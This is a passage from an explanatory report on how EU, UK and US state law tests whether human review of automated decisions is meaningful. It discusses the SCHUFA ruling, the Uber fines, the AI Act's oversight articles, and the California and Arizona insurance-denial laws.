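In the EU, a process may still fall under Article 22 even when a human genuinely makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that it only produced scores and the lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). According to Rijo's summary of the ruling, a score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

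The court relied on the finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Like a test based on the override rate, this does not distinguish between banks that let the score settle the matter and banks whose loan officers examine each application and agree with the score. The judgment is easiest to apply when the score triggers the refusal. It is less clear how much independent assessment a bank would need before it no longer counted as drawing strongly on the score.

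Without the ruling, if the agency only scored people and the bank only followed the scores, each could point to the other when a refused borrower asked for an explanation. The benefits office could face the same question if it bought recommendations from a contractor and its caseworkers confirmed nearly all of them.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in two cases about companies that use their own software. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had challenged automated decisions about their accounts and pay. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed suspected fraud before it deactivated the drivers, but the court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. This ruling is especially relevant to rubber-stamping because Uber lost even though it could point to human reviewers. In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to automated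 deductions from drivers' earnings.

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out, and the authority found that Uber had told them too little about the process. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France.

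According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority held that human review must be effective and capable of changing the outcome, and that Uber's wasn't. Uber has appealed. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that it strongly disagreed and that its policies include human reviews. Uber has since changed the practices at issue. Even if the fine is upheld, the decision may offer limited guidance on borderline cases, because the authority found no meaningful human involvement at all.

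The Dutch authority has also worked on guidance for organisations. In 2025 it consulted on what makes human intervention meaningful, including practical obstacles such as time pressure and unclear screens. These obstacles are closer to the causes of rubber-stamping than whether a reviewer's job description gives them authority to override.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring and eligibility for public benefits, whether or not a person makes the final decision. An organisation therefore can't avoid the oversight duties by appointing a nominal reviewer, though it might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way.

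Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

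Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They cover less of self-control and fitting intentions, though "support" could reasonably include enough time to do the work.

Staying aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. In the Lahore trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training, and professionals in the European Commission's own experiment followed a biased system despite a warning. A developer could meet this part of Article 14 with an on-screen warning that changes very little.

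The Act goes further for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

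### American laws on denying care

Some American states have written narrower rules for health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the specific medical issue must decide whether care is medically necessary, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

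Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial that is based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

These laws come closer than a general requirement for meaningful involvement to describing an examination of the case. An insurer that showed its directors only a list of claims, as former Cigna employees described, could hardly argue that the directors had considered each patient's history. Both laws also focus on decisions against the patient, so clinicians don't have to review every approval and can concentrate on cases where a mistake could leave someone without treatment.

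But a director could open the medical history, read the software's recommendation and adopt it without forming a view of her own. Arizona forbids her from relying solely on the recommendation, but she could still rely on it very heavily. Neither law requires her to reach a judgement before she sees the software's answer.

### What the tests leave unproved

The tests examine different parts of a review:

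| Test | Authority and competence | Influence on the result | Time | Evidence considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22A, with the draft guidance | Both | Reviewer can change the outcome | Before the decision applies; no minimum | Relevant data and factors |
| EU Article 22, with the guidelines | Both | Actual influence on the decision | No minimum | All relevant data |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not the main question | How strongly the decision draws on the score | Not the main question | Not the main question |
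| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Both, with training and support | Overseer can override or stop the system | No minimum | Overseer can interpret the output |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent clinician | Clinician makes the determination | No minimum for each review | History, circumstances and provider's recommendation |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director | Independent medical judgement | No minimum for each review | More than another source's recommendation |

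Setting no minimum review time is defensible, because a caseworker could wait out any minimum before clicking. But a regulator could compare the number of decisions with the hours available to make them. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short to read a patient's record, whatever the reviewer's training or authority.

None of these tests requires proof that the reviewer would have rejected a wrong recommendation. Marsh has the authority to change decisions, knows the rules and opens every file, and his office could document all of this for a regulator across 1,000 reviews. He would still fail the requirement to assess each decision, but the regulator couldn't tell from the record. Results from seeded errors would be much stronger evidence, and an organisation that wanted to demonstrate meaningful involvement could collect them voluntarily.

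The tests don't show that the review improves decisions either. Okoro satisfies the British criteria far better than Marsh, and her office has 55 wrong decisions instead of 50. Data protection law can reasonably accept that result, since it also protects a person's ability to question a decision and get an answer. But an agency shouldn't cite compliance as evidence of accuracy.

### Asking for more than people can do

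Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies applies to much of this law. If people cannot reliably catch a system's errors, a legal duty to oversee it may require them to do something they can't, and then give the organisation someone to blame. Experiments on automation bias support part of this objection. So does the case of the ICO's manager, who only glanced at the red candidates although she had been trained to review every rating.

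Regulators' partial answer is that the capacity depends on working conditions. The ICO expects organisations to train reviewers, give them authority and let them override recommendations without fear. It also expects employers to change a process in which managers rely only on fit scores. These steps should help where the obstacle is fear, ignorance or workload, but they help much less where the reviewer is worse at the task than the software and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong.

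For such cases, the better answer from the British regulator, the ICO, is that an organisation can openly treat the decision as automated and provide the safeguards. Somebody must still handle the requests for intervention, and she will usually know what the software decided before she starts. In guidance that the ICO quotes, the EU's data protection authorities call for a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything new that the affected person has supplied.

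That new information gives her an advantage over the caseworker who first saw the claim. If the refusal letter shows which wages the office counted for March, the man can point out the mistake and attach the payslip, so she knows what to check. A letter that says only "income above limit" would not show him what to correct. It would also fall short of the ICO's draft, which requires an explanation of the factors behind the individual decision.
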